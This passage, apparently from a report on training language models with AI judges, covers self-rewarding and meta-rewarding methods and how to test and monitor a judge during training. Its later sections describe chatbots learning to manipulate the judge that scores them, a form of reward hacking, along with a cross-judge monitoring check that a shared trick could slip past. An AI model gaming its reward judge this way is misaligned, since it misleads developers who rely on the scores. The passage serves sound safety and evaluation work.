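A chatbot can also judge its own answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B write several answers to each request, score them with a judging prompt, and learn from the resulting preferences through DPO. Over three rounds of this, the model improved both at following instructions and at judging. It outperformed an early GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, but a language model also does the judging for that leaderboard.

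*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that if the chatbot improves but its judging doesn't, the rewards become less informative and easier to exploit. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to prevent this by having the model also evaluate its own verdicts and learn from those evaluations. On one measure, the model's agreement with people rose from 57.7% after the first round to 66.6% after the second, then fell to 63.0% by the fourth. Two other measures followed the same pattern, so this training didn't keep improving the model's judging.

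The best evidence for self-improvement comes from Lee and colleagues, because people rated the results. In one experiment, the chatbot started training as exactly the same model as the judge. After training, people preferred its replies to those of the original model 66% of the time. This result fits the idea that a model can recognise better answers than it usually writes, but it comes from a single training run on one task.

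Reference answers from an outside source can help a self-judging model further. Shi and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on reference answers from DeepSeek-V3, then had each model judge its own new answers with those references in the prompt. On average, the models scored 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points higher on Arena-Hard than models that judged themselves without references. The method needs no preference labels, but a stronger model or skilled people must write the references.

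### What to test before training on a judge

Current evidence supports using a judge for many of the labels used to train a model, but not for all of the labels used to check the result. A developer can reject a judge that agrees poorly with people on a fixed set of answers, but needs evidence from training itself before accepting one for training. Lee and colleagues similarly think researchers should ultimately assess a reward model by using it to train a model and having people evaluate that model.

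A short trial run can provide evidence on whether a judge's verdicts can replace human labels. People compare the model's answers from before and after training without knowing which is which, and the analysis controls for length. Training a second model on human labels would show how much worse, if at all, the judge's labels work. The trial should also record how often the judge gives several answers to the same question equal rewards, since the model may learn little from an accurate judge that produces many ties.

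A trial can't rule out problems that appear only later. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, scores rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly as the chatbots found ways to manipulate the judge. *Rubric Dropout* suggests grading the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family, and watching whether the gap between their scores grows. A growing gap is a warning, but the gap may stay steady if the same trick works on both judges. People therefore need to read some of the newest answers throughout training, especially after a sudden jump in the score.

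The final evaluation should not depend on the training judge or a closely related model, since either may favour habits the model learned from that judge. Lee and colleagues recommend treating the labels of trained human experts as the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law. Those experts need to label answers from the end of training, because a judge that was right about the model's early answers may be wrong about the kinds of answers the model learned to write later.
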